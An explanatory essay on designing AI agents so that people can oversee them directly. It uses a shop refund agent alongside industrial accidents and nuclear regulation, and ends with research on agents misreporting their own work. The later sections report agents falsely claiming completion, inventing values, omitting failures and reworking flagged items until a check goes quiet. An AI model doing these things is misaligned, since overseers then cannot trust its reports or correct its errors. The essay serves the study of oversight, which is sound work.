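# Designing AI systems so that people can oversee them directly

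## What direct oversight means

Human oversight of an AI system means noticing when the system goes wrong and doing something about it. A person can do this through the system, by asking it what it did and telling it what to do next, or without its involvement.

Suppose an online shop uses an AI agent to handle customer requests. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task in several steps by using tools, and this one uses an order database, an email account and a payment service. It handles 1,000 requests a day, most of them for refunds and changes to orders. A customer writes that a kettle arrived broken, and a few minutes later the agent reports "refund processed". To check that report, the employee who is responsible for the agent's work can ask the agent whether the refund went through, or she can log in to the payment service herself and look at its ledger, which records the money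 it has moved.

If she asks the agent whether the payment was made, its second answer comes from the same source as its first. Even an honest agent that mistook an error message for a confirmation may well make the same mistake again. A ledger entry exists because the payment service sent the money, and it gives the amount, the account and the time. If the entry is missing, the customer has not been paid.

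The employee is the overseer, the person responsible for noticing when an AI system goes wrong and for intervening. The agent is the overseen AI, the system she watches and controls. When she questions the agent, she uses a mediated channel, a route for information or commands whose content the overseen AI can write, select, delay or change. The ledger gives her a direct channel, which the overseen AI cannot write to, filter, delay or change.

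The agent adds an entry to the ledger each time it requests a refund, but it cannot create an entry without money moving or alter one afterwards. If each entry also has a box for the reason, and the agent fills it in, the overseer sees the amount and time directly but has only the agent's word that the "item arrived damaged".

### Watching and controlling

Seeing what a system does and being able to change it are separate abilities. In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) reserve "control" for operational measures that prevent failures before or while a system runs, and "oversight" for governance and review after the fact. They complain that people often use the two words interchangeably, and common usage does call both activities oversight. Their point that a person who watches in order to prevent harm also needs some means of control holds under either usage.

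Each ability can be direct or mediated, which gives four arrangements. In the shop they look like this:

| | Direct control | Mediated control |
|---|---|---|
| **Direct observation** | The overseer reads the ledger, and can cancel the agent's access at the payment service. | She reads the ledger, but can halt refunds only by sending the agent a message. |
| **Mediated observation** | She reads the agent's daily summary, and can cancel its access at the payment service. | She reads the agent's summary and replies to it in the same chat window. |

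An overseer who has the ledger but no switch may watch wrong refunds go out while the agent works through a queue it started before reading her message. If she has the switch but only the agent's summary, she could stop the refunds at once but may never learn that any of them are wrong.

Direct oversight also depends on timing. According to *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026), a survey of agents that act in digital and physical settings, an overseer must be able to inspect evidence, reject or modify a plan, pause the work, revoke credentials and restore a safe state. The paper calls a request for approval "notification rather than control" if the agent has already taken an irreversible step. For example, an approval button gives the overseer no control over an irreversible payment to the wrong account if the button appears after the money has been sent.

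### A test for directness

A person overseeing a payment sees a web page that software at the payment service builds from a database, not the payment itself. Control engineers write X for the true state of a process, which people can know only experimentally, and Y for the measured state that comes back to them (Sheridan, 1984, *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*). An overseer always sees some version of Y. Manheim and Homewood use a car's speedometer as their example of a monitoring device. The driver learns the car's speed through the speedometer, which measures it better than the driver's senses do.

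Whether the overseen AI can get at any of the instruments in between therefore matters much more than how many there are. The definition of a mediated channel covers four ways the AI can affect the information. The agent *writes* it when it composes the sentence "refund processed". It *selects* when it picks 20 of the day's refunds for a report, even if it describes all 20 correctly. It *delays* when failed payments arrive in its own inbox and it passes them on at the end of the day. It *changes* the information when it turns an export from the ledger into a table and drops a column. The same four checks apply to commands. An agent that receives "stop all refunds" as text can finish its queue first, or interpret the order as covering only new requests.

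The test depends on what the overseen AI can do, so an overseer can apply it without judging whether the agent would mislead her. It catches ordinary bugs as readily as deception. Directness is also a matter of degree. If an agent can read the ledger but not edit it, the channel is direct. If the agent also holds an administrator's password that it has never used, the channel is weaker than it looks, though still better than a chat with the agent.

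### Hard cases

An agent's model usually runs inside ordinary software that carries its requests to the tools and brings back the replies. This software can log each request as it leaves and each reply as it arrives, so that the model does not control how they are recorded. The log is less reliable if the agent has permission to edit the files where it is stored, or if the model fills in some of its fields. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes a structured record that includes fields filled in by the model. It acknowledges that these contain the agent's report of its reasoning, which may be a coherent story made up afterwards. The paper therefore adds a separate check at the transport layer, where messages travel, so that people can compare the agent's report with the messages actually sent and received. It also defends the self-written fields by comparing them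 to doctors' case notes, which auditors rely on even though the doctor wrote them. That is a fair reason to keep the fields, but they remain a mediated channel because the agent writes them.

The log also raises the question of where the overseen AI ends. Manheim and Homewood describe a production line followed by a quality check, which a manager can treat either as two systems, one inspecting the other, or as a single system that includes a person. The shop has the same choice. If the overseer is worried about the model, the surrounding software is separate from what she is checking, and its log is useful evidence. But if she is worried about the whole product, which could have a bug that marks every request "succeeded", the log is part of what she is checking, and she has to go to the ledger.

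Suppose the company that sells an agent also supplies a dashboard showing "982 requests completed today". Whether this allows direct oversight depends on where the number comes from. If the dashboard counts the requests the agent marked as done, the oversight is still mediated by the agent. If it queries the payment service, the oversight is direct, because the agent cannot change the figure. There is still reason to doubt the vendor, which chose what to count and has a product to sell. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) separates doubts of this kind by grading an audit's independence on three scales: the principal (who does the auditing), the substrate (the underlying model) and the evidence. The vendor's dashboard could score well on evidence but badly on principal.

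An overseer may ask a second AI model whether the agent did its job. If the second model reads only the agent's own report, its verdict rests entirely on what the agent wrote. A second model that reads the ledger has better evidence, and the agent cannot write its verdict, but the overseer now depends on another AI that can make mistakes, possibly the same ones as the agent. According to *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, two agents on the same substrate that confirm each other amount to "one opinion, not two". In that paper's mathematical model, an internal audit that uses the same model family and the provider's own logs finds nothing in the worst case. This result follows from how the mathematical model treats self-reported evidence and has not been measured on real audits, so it shows that such a failure is possible but not how often it happens.

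**True evidence that the AI chose to point to.** Suppose an agent writes "refund processed" and gives the number of the ledger entry. The overseer logs in herself, finds the entry, and sees that it is genuine. She now has direct evidence that this customer got a refund, even though the agent told her where to look. (A screenshot of the ledger would not give her this, since the agent could have altered it.) But she can't tell from this entry whether refunds are going well today, because she has seen only what the agent selected. To find out, she can choose entries from the ledger herself, at random or by size. Starting from the ledger also turns up refunds the agent never mentioned, which she could not find by following up its reports.

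### From supervisory control to the ironies of automation

The problem is older than AI agents. In the 1960s, engineers steering mechanical arms remotely found that signal delays made continuous manual control very hard. One remedy was to give goals to a computer at the far end and let it manage the movements. Engineers called this supervisory control, and Thomas Sheridan of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology did much to define it. *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984), a workshop report he edited, identifies the key characteristic of such a system as mediation by an intelligent computer, "akin to a knowledgeable human staff member". Because the supervisor "always sees and acts through the computer", they may be unable to tell whether it is responding to feedback from the process or simply running through its instructions.

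For these engineers, mediation was the purpose of the design. The report divides the supervisor's work into planning, instructing, monitoring, intervening and learning, and it treats monitoring and intervening as separate functions, much as the table above does. Its simplest example is an elevator operator who sees a passenger coming with his own eyes and presses the "door open" button, with only a few relays between his finger and the door. In the most elaborate systems, the computer interprets commands, summarizes results and gives advice. Even so, Sheridan's account of robots for space work in *Teleoperation, Telepresence, and Telerobotics* gives the supervisor raw sensory data on request, in addition to the computer's reports of accomplishments and difficulties. Raw data that arrives through the same computer can still be selected or delayed, so it is only a partial remedy by the test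 above.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge drew on process plants and aircraft cockpits to argue that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These tasks include monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails. Taking over requires skills that fade without use. It also requires a detailed sense of the plant's current state, which an operator who has only been watching does not have. Monitoring is also hard because people cannot keep up visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens, as studies of vigilance had shown. The plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, and somebody has to notice when the alarm fails.

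Bainbridge called monitoring a computer's decisions "an impossible task" for a person. The designers installed the computer because it decides faster than a person and takes more into account. A person therefore cannot verify in real time that it follows its rules, and can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. She asked how a person could know which decisions to accept if human judgement was too poor for the job in the first place.

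One remedy she passed on came from two engineers, Jervis and Pope, and she found it "ironic but sensible": direct-wired displays for the main process information, and software displays for quantitative detail. This gives the overseer a direct channel for what matters most, with a mediated one beside it. She also described a problem that direct wiring alone would not solve. Automatic control can hide a failure by compensating for it, so the reading stays normal until the system can no longer cope. A refund agent could do the same by retrying failed payments until they succeed. The ledger would look normal while the number of retries rose, and the overseer would need the payment service's record of requests to see the increase.

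### The disagreement in outline

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper from August 2026, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) apply Bainbridge's argument to AI agents. Companies and regulators answer worries about agents by promising a "human in the loop", a person who supervises and approves. Mitchell and her colleagues argue that this promise means something only if that person "can independently see into the loop". They say that agents produce intermediate steps faster than anyone can review them and can give misleading accounts of their own behavior, and that what users see in current designs is what the system reports about itself. They add that long use of such systems weakens the overseer's own judgement. One remedy they propose is to compare an agent's summary with the raw log of its actions. They also recommend that the agent finish a unit of work and present all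 the changes together for review, which again leaves part of the presentation to the agent.

The reply starts with the number of checks. If checking a refund took two minutes, the 1,000 checks the shop has to make every day would take more than 33 hours. Sheridan and Hennessy had already observed that a supervisor cannot be aware of everything in a complex system at once, and that people who cannot cope with the details need someone or something to summarize them. They thought the best solution was probably to offer both a mode closer to the details and one that works through an "intelligent intermediary" the operator can trust. Recent work assumes that people must choose what to check. *What Did the Agent Actually Do?* (2026) tries to identify the consequential decisions of software-writing agents, so that people can focus on verifying those. Manheim and Homewood point out that speed or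 cost sometimes rules out human review altogether, as with the automatic control of a fuel injector, so engineers can only build in limits beforehand.

The two positions are closer than they sound, because a direct channel does not require a person to read every line. A short program can compare the ledger with the order database every night and list each refund that has no matching order, without involving the agent. But no such program can establish whether the kettle was really broken when it arrived, and one person cannot investigate 1,000 such questions a day. The overseer therefore needs something to choose which cases she examines, and the main dispute is over how much of the choosing the overseen AI may do.

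## Finding where the AI stands between the overseer and the facts

The overseer sees the shop through the chat window that came with the agent, a daily summary that somebody once asked for, and a few logins from before the agent arrived. She did not design this setup. Before she decides how much the agent may choose, she has to find out how much it already chooses. Safety engineers have a method suited to finding this out.

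### Drawing the control structure

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a way of finding hazards in a design before they cause an accident. It starts from the observation that accidents can happen even when no part has failed. Leveson and Thomas (2018), whose handbook teaches the method, give the example of the Mars Polar Lander. The spacecraft's landing legs set off false sensor signals as they unfolded. This was normal for the sensors, but nobody had included it in the software's requirements, so the software took the signals to mean that the spacecraft had landed and shut down the descent engines 40 metres above the planet. Testing each component against its specification would have found nothing wrong.

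STPA therefore looks at how the parts control one another. *Introduction to STPA* (Thomas, 2020) builds the method from a simple loop in which a controller, which may be a person or a program, sends control actions to a process and receives feedback from it. The controller uses the feedback and other information to form beliefs about the process, then chooses its next action based on those beliefs. If the beliefs are false, the controller can do harm even while following its rules perfectly.

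The analysis has four steps. The analyst first lists the losses to prevent and the states of the system that could lead to them. For the shop, the losses are money paid to the wrong person and customers who never get the money they are owed. The analyst then draws the system with the people in authority at the top, the automated controllers below them and the process at the bottom, showing commands running down the page and feedback running up.

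In the third step, the analyst asks how each command could cause a loss. With "stop all refunds", for example, the overseer might fail to give the command while wrong refunds are going out, or give it when nothing is wrong and leave customers waiting. She might also give it an hour too late, or lift it before anyone has fixed the fault.

The last step is to look for causes. A controller may give the wrong command, for instance because it received incorrect feedback. A correct command may also have no effect because it never arrived, the receiver ignored it, or the device that should have carried it out broke down. If the overseer watches and commands the agent only through the chat window, the agent can cause both problems. Its mistaken summary can keep her from ordering a stop, and if she does order one, the agent's unfinished queue can prevent it from working.

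Leveson and Thomas report that in every comparison with older methods, STPA found all the causes the others found and many more, often in software. They advocate the method, so their claim should be discounted somewhat. The overseer doesn't need the claim to be true, because she can learn a lot from the drawing and one extra mark.

### Tracing each item to its source

In the shop's drawing the overseer is at the top, the agent is in the middle, and the payment service, the order database and the email account are at the bottom. She draws a line for every route by which she learns something or gets something done. Then she lists what she must know and be able to do in order to prevent the losses. She follows each item along its line to the place where the fact first arises, such as the payment leaving the shop's account or the customer typing an email. Wherever the agent can write, select,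 delay or change what passes along the line, she makes a mark. Written out as a table, the result might look like this:

| What the overseer needs | How she gets it now | What the agent can do to it | A route outside the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| To know whether a refund went out | The agent's message | Write it | The payment service's ledger |
| To know whether the amount was right | The order record in the database | Change the record | The customer's original payment in the ledger |
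| To know what the customer asked for | The agent's summary of the email | Write it, leave things out | A copy of the email that the mail server keeps |
| To hear from dissatisfied customers | Replies to the agent's email account | Answer them, or leave them unread | A complaints address that the agent cannot open |
| To stop refunds | A message to the agent | Finish its queue first, or read the order narrowly | Cancelling the agent's access at the payment service |
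| To pay a customer the agent missed | A message to the agent | Delay it, or pay the wrong amount | Her own login at the payment service |

The third column has to come from the permission settings at each service, because if she asked the agent what it can alter, she would be relying on the agent to identify the channels it mediates.

The exercise can reveal that a check depends on the agent even when it runs without the agent's help, as in the second row. A program compares the ledger with the order database every night, but the agent can write to that database because it also handles order changes. Suppose the agent misreads a request, changes an order from one kettle to three, and refunds three. The ledger and the database now match, so the program reports nothing. The record of the customer's original payment, which the agent cannot edit, still shows the price of one kettle.

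Complaints are easy to overlook. A customer whose refund never arrives will notice, and will probably write to the address in the shop's last email. The agent reads that mailbox, so the shop could lose one of its best warnings without anyone deciding to give it up.

She doesn't have to replace every marked line. She can keep the daily summary as it is if, for each loss on her list, she has at least one way to notice it and one way to act on it, both outside the agent's reach. But even these can mislead her or stop working. She can check the last column using questions drawn from three well-documented accidents, all from before AI agents existed.

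### The lamp at Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania opened to release pressure, as it should have, but then failed to close. Cooling water escaped from the reactor for more than two hours. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island found that a lamp in the control room showed only that a signal to close the valve had been sent. The operators took it to mean that the valve had closed, and did not heed other signs that it was still open.

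Emergency pumps had started automatically to replace the lost water. The operators were watching the water level in the pressurizer, the vessel below the valve, and feared that the system was filling up, so they cut the pumps' flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. Much of the reactor core was then uncovered for long periods and was severely damaged. According to the commission, the core would not have been damaged, even with the valve open, if the operators had not reduced the flow.

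The lamp was wired to the command signal, not to the valve itself. It showed the command correctly, and the valve could not alter what it showed, so it was a direct channel in the sense of the definition. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island records that the plant had installed the lamp because the same valve had stuck open a year earlier.

The pressurizer reading caused a similar difficulty, because operators can misjudge how much water a reactor holds from a gauge that shows the level in one vessel. In 1977 a relief valve of the same kind had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant, and the water level in the pressurizer rose while the pressure fell. Operators there also interfered with the emergency pumps, apparently because of the rising level. Nothing serious followed, because the plant was running at 9 percent power and someone closed a second valve in the line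 after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the manufacturer warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well uncover the core, but neither the manufacturer nor the regulator passed on the right instructions to other plants.

The overseer needs to know whether a display shows what somebody ordered or what happened. Suppose the software around the agent's model records "refund request sent, 14:02". The agent cannot edit this line, and the line is true, but it would still be true if the payment service had rejected the request a second later. A reply of "accepted" is not much better if it means only that the service has queued the refund. The ledger entry comes later, once money has moved, but even that does not show that the customer's bank has credited the account.

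Besides the lamp, the commission criticized the operators' training, the emergency procedures and the control room, where over 100 alarms went off early in the accident and the printer that listed them fell more than an hour behind. Some of the best evidence survived by luck, because the manufacturer had never removed a temporary data recorder it connected when the plant started up.

### The Therac-25's missing interlocks

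The Therac-25 was a hospital machine that treated tumours with electron beams or X-rays. Between June 1985 and January 1987 it gave massive overdoses to six people, and some of them died. Leveson's *Medical Devices* notes that the accidents were never officially investigated. The standard account is *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* (Leveson and Turner, 1993), which is based on lawsuits and regulators' files. Leveson and Turner could not see the manufacturer's internal records on how it developed the software.

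An earlier model, the Therac-20, had mechanical interlocks that blocked it from running in an unsafe state, and separate circuits that monitored the electron beam. The manufacturer chose not to duplicate all of these in the Therac-25 and relied more on software. The same program accepted the prescription, set up the machine, checked its condition, turned the beam on and off, and controlled the operator's display. A programming error could therefore put the machine in a dangerous state and also corrupt the checks and display that should have revealed it.

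The machine had sensors for measuring the dose, but the unexpectedly intense beam saturated them, and they showed a low dose. Leveson and Turner conclude that the patients' reactions were the only real sign of how serious the problem was. After the first known overdose, in Georgia, the patient told the technician that the machine had burned her, and the technician replied that this was not possible. The manufacturer gave similar assurances to hospitals in Washington state and Texas the following year. Its 1983 safety analysis had excluded programming errors and put the chance of the event "Computer selects wrong energy" at one in 100 billion.

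The Therac-20 provides something close to a controlled comparison with the Therac-25. Leveson and Turner point out that it contained the same software error implicated in the deaths in Texas. Its hardware interlocks limited the consequences, and nobody was hurt. One of the eventual repairs to the Therac-25 was a circuit that detects unsafe radiation and shuts off the beam after a single pulse, whatever the software is doing.

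The overseer should ask whether a check shares any parts with what it checks. In the shop, a nightly program might recalculate every refund and compare its result with the ledger. If the agent and the program use the same code to convert euros to pounds, an error in that code produces the same wrong amount twice and the comparison finds no discrepancy. Shared data, a shared password or a shared server can cause similar failures. A check may also be less independent than it looks. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, Leveson observes that software often controls the hardware backups that remain.

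Leveson and Turner call the user interface "really a side issue" in this case, though people sometimes present it as a lesson about confusing screens. A clearer screen would still have displayed information from the faulty program.

### The silent alarms in Ohio

On the afternoon of 14 August 2003, the alarms stopped working in the control room of FirstEnergy, an electricity company in Ohio. The official report, the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, puts the last valid alarm at 14:14. The alarm program had stalled while processing a single event. New data piled up behind that event until it overflowed the program's memory, and no more alarms reached the operators' screens or the printed log. FirstEnergy had no alarm for a failure of the alarm system itself, so the operators couldn't tell from their quiet screens that anything was wrong.

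Between 15:05 and 15:42, three high-voltage lines touched overgrown trees and shut down. Each shutdown left the other lines with more power to carry. Shortly after 16:00, the failures began to spread through eight American states and into Canada. The Los Angeles Times' *Ohio Utility Faulted in Blackout* called it the largest outage in North American history.

When FirstEnergy's main server failed at 14:41, its programs moved automatically to a backup server, including the alarm program, which was still stalled. The backup failed 13 minutes later. Technicians restarted the main server at 15:08, and the start-up diagnostics correctly showed that every expected process was running, but the alarm program was producing no alarms. The technicians did not ask the operators whether the alarms were working again. They first learned of the alarm problem at 15:42, when an operator told them.

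Paper charts in the control room showed the load on important lines. When both servers went down, the paper kept scrolling and each pen kept drawing the last valid measurement as a flat line. The investigators found no sign that any operator noticed. A few charts were wired directly, bypassing the computers, and worked all afternoon, but they mainly showed the frequency of the current, which was of little use in running the grid that day. Jervis and Pope's advice to wire the main displays directly helps only if those displays show the right quantities.

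Throughout the alarm failure, the rest of FirstEnergy's system kept collecting accurate readings and sending them to neighbouring companies. One of these, AEP, called at 14:32 about a line that had briefly tripped. Because the failed alarm system had shown nothing, the FirstEnergy operator set the report aside as inaccurate or irrelevant. *Extending the human controller methodology in Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)*, Thornberry's 2014 thesis, adds to STPA causes of this kind, in which a person receives feedback but fails to detect it or misinterprets it.

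The organization that coordinated the regional grid should have been a second line of defence. Earlier that day, one of its analysts had switched off the automatic trigger for a program that estimated the state of the grid, to fix a fault. He fixed it but forgot to switch the trigger back on before going to lunch. Because of this and other problems, the early-warning tools were effectively out of service from 12:15 to 16:04. The two failures were unrelated, but independent safeguards can still fail at the same time.

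The overseer also needs to know whether her screen would look different if the monitoring had stopped working. At the shop, "failed refunds today: 0" could mean that no refunds failed or that the program counting failures crashed at noon. A time stamp beside the figure helps if it shows when the program last read the ledger rather than when the page last loaded. An end-to-end test is a stronger safeguard. Once an hour, the shop attempts a refund that is bound to fail, and the overseer sees whether the failure appears on her screen. This catches a program that is running but doing nothing, which FirstEnergy's start-up diagnostics could not detect.

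The North American Electric Reliability Council's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004) traces the causes to decisions and failures to act by people and organizations, and rejects explanations that stop at the equipment, such as "the alarm processor failed". That is a reason to include people in the drawing too. FirstEnergy's servers paged the technicians as each server failed, but the technicians did not tell the control room.

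### The arithmetic of shared faults

A common-cause failure is one fault that disables both a system and the check on it. The stalled program that brought down the main server and then its backup is a nearly pure example. Leveson and Thomas describe another from 2013, when two aircraft batteries malfunctioned within two weeks, although the manufacturer had expected such an event once in 10 million flight hours. The aircraft had fans and valves to direct smoke out of the cabin, but the battery malfunction also shut down the unit that powered them, so the valves could not move.

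Invented figures for the shop show how much this matters. Suppose the agent gets 5 percent of its requests wrong, which is 50 a day, and a check misses 10 percent of the errors it looks at. If the misses have nothing to do with the cause of the errors, the share of requests that are wrong and go unnoticed is

0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, or 0.5 percent.

That is 5 requests a day. Now suppose that 30 percent of the errors come from faults that also disable the check, like the faulty currency code. The check catches none of those. It still misses 10 percent of the remaining 70 percent, so the unnoticed share becomes

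0.05 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.10) = 0.0185, or 1.85 percent.

The shop now overlooks 18.5 wrong requests a day on average, 3.7 times as many as before, although the agent makes errors no more often and the check, when it works, misses no larger a share of them. In general, if *e* is the error rate, *m* the share of errors that a working check misses, and *s* the share of errors that disable the check, then the share of requests that are wrong and go unnoticed is *e* × (*s* + (1 − *s*) × *m*).

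The formula helps decide what to improve. One option is to add a second check of the same kind. We assume that it misses 10 percent independently of the first, but that the same faults disable both. Another is to rebuild the existing check so that it shares less with the agent.

| Arrangement | Wrong requests that go unnoticed each day |
|---|---|
| One check that shares no faults with the agent | 5 |
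| One check, disabled by 30% of errors | 18.5 |
| Two such checks, both disabled by the same 30% | about 15.4 |
| One check, disabled by 10% of errors | 9.5 |

The second check achieves little because it cannot catch the 15 errors a day that disable both. Reducing the overlap does more good with less equipment. If shared faults cause more than one error in eleven and a check misses 10 percent of the rest, shared faults account for most of the unnoticed errors.

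Shared faults also distort measurements of how well the check works. An overseer might plant 100 known errors, find that the check catches 90, and conclude that it misses 10 percent. If none of her planted errors came from a fault that also disables the check, she has measured *m* and learned nothing about *s*. Under the second arrangement in the table, the check actually misses 37 percent of errors. She can find *s* only by examining actual errors and determining whether the cause of each one also affected the check. She will rarely know *s* well, which is a good reason to look for shared parts in the drawing.

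### A rule from the nuclear industry

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) faced this problem when computers began running reactor safety systems. Plants have several copies of a safety system so that if one breaks, the others still work. Identical software weakens this protection because a design error in one copy is in all of them. *Branch Technical Position 7-19* (2024), the NRC's guidance for reviewers, lists identical designs, identical copies of software and unidentified dependencies as sources of common-cause failure, and warns about shared networks and power supplies. It also says that digital systems, apart from a few simple designs, can't be tested completely.

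The Commission set its policy in 1993 in response to staff paper SECY-93-087. The NRC's *Relevant Text from the Staff Requirement Memorandum to SECY-93-087* requires an applicant to analyse how common-cause failures would affect the plant. If such a failure could disable a safety function, a different means of doing the job must be available, with documented reasons why the same fault is unlikely to affect it. Under the policy's fourth point, people in the control room must have displays for monitoring the plant and manual controls for starting critical safety functions. These displays and controls must be "independent and diverse from the safety computer system", where "diverse" means different in design.

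The analysis begins by assuming that the failure has happened. The NRC holds that traditional design analysis cannot predict how likely these failures are, but that engineers can still work out the consequences. *Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994) turned this into a procedure for finding the weak points. The overseer at the shop can do a simple version with her table. She crosses out every route that depends on the agent's software, including the vendor's dashboard if it runs on the same servers, and looks at what is left.

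The requirement was never absolute, and the Commission has loosened it over time. In 1993 it dropped a demand that the displays and controls be "safety grade", the strictest class of equipment, and treated staff proposals such as hardwiring as guidance for case-by-case judgement. According to the National Academies, the fourth point did not apply to existing plants. In August 2022 the NRC's staff asked the Commission to let applicants use the size of the risk to justify their designs, including designs with no diverse automatic system (Dorman, 2022, *Expansion of Current Policy on Potential Common-Cause Failures*). The Commission agreed in May 2023, with changes. The NRC's *SRM-SECY-22-0076 Digital I&C Guidance Development* (2023) quotes the new fourth point, which still calls for independent and diverse displays and controls but lets an applicant propose something else if the plant is equally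 safe.

This history shows what a cautious regulator considered proportionate, not how many accidents the displays have prevented. The shop can borrow the narrow scope of the NRC's requirements, which don't call for a second copy of every gauge. The NRC gives five examples of critical safety functions for existing reactors, including controlling the nuclear reaction and removing heat from the core, and the manual controls must work on whole systems rather than on each pump and valve. The equivalent for a refund agent might be a running total of the money going out, taken from the payment service, and a way to cut off all refunds at once. One person can handle both, even if she could never review 1,000 requests.

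Under the guidance, reviewers should also check the route a shutdown command takes. If the signal can reach the reactor's final device only through equipment that also runs the plant day to day, everything along that route should be in the highest safety category. An overseer's stop control depends on shared equipment in the same way if she cancels the agent's access through a gateway that also carries the agent's own traffic.

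### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

The three questions carry over easily to AI agents, because software also has commands that fail, shared parts, and monitors that stop working without warning. The comparison is weaker for the agent itself, because an agent composes its own reports and a valve does not. The lamp at Three Mile Island had a fixed meaning, which an engineer could have discovered by following the wire. When an agent writes "refund processed", it may have received a confirmation from the payment service, misread an error message, or never sent a request. The sentence looks the same in each case, and agents do sometimes claim work they have not done.

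When an overseer doubts the agent, the agent can give a fluent explanation that includes an amount, a time and an apology for the confusion. The overseer may settle for that explanation instead of looking for other evidence, which an operator who doubted the lamp had to do.

The drawing also goes out of date faster. A valve gets a new connection to the control room only when somebody installs one. An agent that can use a browser and run programs may reach systems that nobody considered when giving it those tools, and an employee can widen its permissions in a minute to clear a backlog. The overseer has to recheck her marks after every change to the agent's tools or access.

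The arithmetic needs a similar warning, because the share of errors a check misses may not stay fixed. Leveson and Thomas point out that the older methods of hazard analysis treat failures as random events with a probability, which does not hold for software or people. An agent may fit this assumption even less well than ordinary software, because it can respond to the check. Suppose the agent sees every refund that the nightly program flags, and reworks each one until the flag disappears. Some of the corrections will be genuine, but others may only change the data the program looks at, for example by editing the order record. The number of flags falls in both cases, while the errors that remain are increasingly ones the program cannot detect.

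In other respects the shop is better off than a reactor. Its ledger already exists, a login costs little, and a wrong refund does less harm than a damaged core. The overseer can probably get direct evidence about every payment, but not about whether a kettle arrived broken. For that, the most the overseer can see is the customer's email and perhaps a photograph, and someone still has to judge whether to believe them.

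## How AI agents misreport their own work

Since 2025, several research groups have measured how often agents' reports on their own work are wrong. They have agents work in simulated shops, mailboxes and file systems, where they can compare what an agent reports with what it did. The rates they found range from zero to nearly 100 percent, depending on the model, the kind of fault and how the researchers count.

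### Five kinds of misreport

The overseer at the shop could meet any of these:

| Misreport | What she reads | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| A false claim of completion | "Refund processed." | The payment service rejected the request. |
| An invented value | "The customer paid €49." | The order database returned a blank, and the agent supplied a figure. |
| An omitted failure | "I have updated the delivery address." | The customer also asked to cancel a duplicate order, and the agent tried and failed. |
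| An undisclosed substitution | "The returns policy allows this refund." | The current policy would not open, so the agent used last year's. |
| A summary that drops the detail that mattered | "All 50 refunds went out today." | They did, but two of them paid the same customer for the same kettle. |

She can disprove the false claim of completion by looking for one entry in the ledger. The report that omits a failure and the bad summary are harder to catch because every sentence in them may be true. She can notice the duplicate order only if she knows what the customer asked for.

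Researchers often call such reports deception, but none of them requires an intention to deceive. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?*, take their term "upward deception" from studies of employees who hide bad news from their managers, yet their formal definition leaves motives out. Let *g* be the task, *τ* the full record of what the agent did, and *R* its final report. The function Φ equals 1 if the evidence in front of it indicates that the agent achieved the task, and 0 if not. Upward deception occurs when

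Φ(*R*, *g*) > Φ(*τ*, *g*).

Since Φ can only be 0 or 1, a case meets this definition only when the report indicates success and the record shows failure. An agent that reported success because it misread an error message as a confirmation would meet it.

Guo and colleagues suggest two causes of misreporting, neither of which involves a wish to mislead. Developers train models to give answers that look helpful and complete, and agents keep doing this even when they have nothing to base an answer on. Failures also tend to reach the agent as a short line of text, such as "file not found", with no instruction about what to do next.

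Some of the logs look worse. In one, the agent's program searched for a drug's dose and printed that it had found none. The agent then gave a specific dose, though it clearly had the information that the search had failed. The log cannot show why, but a doctor relying on the answer would have an unsupported number whatever the reason.

### False claims of completion

*From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026), a single-author workshop paper, examines agents that do much the same work as the shop's. It uses 9,876 recorded runs from tau2-bench, a public test of customer-service agents. An AI model plays a customer who wants, for example, to change a flight or return a purchase, and the agent handles the request with its tools. A program then checks whether the database ended up in the right state.

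The agents, built on eight different models, failed 1,730 of these runs. Advani sorted the failures by the agent's closing message. A false success is a claim to have completed a task when the affected system shows otherwise. Advani counted a failure as a false success if the message contained a phrase such as "successfully" or "has been cancelled" and did not admit failure. False successes made up 45 percent of failures in the airline tasks and 47 percent in retail, but only 3 percent in telecom, where the simulated customer could also check the result.

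These percentages are shares of the failed runs. Of all the airline and retail runs, failed or not, about one in ten ended in a false success. The shop's agent gets 50 requests a day wrong, so if the retail percentage applied, it would tell 23 or 24 customers a day that their problem was solved when it was not. Someone would at least have a chance to notice the other failures, since in most of them the agent reports that it could not finish, hands over to a person or asks a question.

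The sorting method is crude because it looks for a confident phrase in a failed run without checking that the phrase refers to the part that went wrong. An agent that truthfully reported a refund but forgot to change an address could count as a false success, although the problem for the overseer would be that the report left out a failure. The error is probably small, because Advani checked 100 of these labels by hand and found that 92 were right.

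False successes made up 13 percent of the failures of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 but 79 percent of those of Qwen3-Max-Thinking, which writes out a long reasoning trace before it answers. In Qwen's failed runs, the trace tended to contain arguments that the action should have worked, but no check of whether it had. The percentages do not show which model produces the most false reports, because that also depends on how often each model fails.

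Advani repeated the analysis on AppWorld, a set of simulated apps for email, payments, music and shopping. Agents in AppWorld record "success" or "fail" in a database when they finish, so the count does not depend on how they phrase a message. In 75.8 percent of the 1,879 failed runs with such an entry, the agent had recorded "success". The models were older, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, so the figure is weak evidence about current systems.

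Advani had to leave out two of the four agent designs because they record "success" every time they finish, whatever the outcome. An overseer reading that record would be like the operators at Three Mile Island, whose indicator lamp showed only that a signal had been sent to close a valve, not whether the valve had closed.

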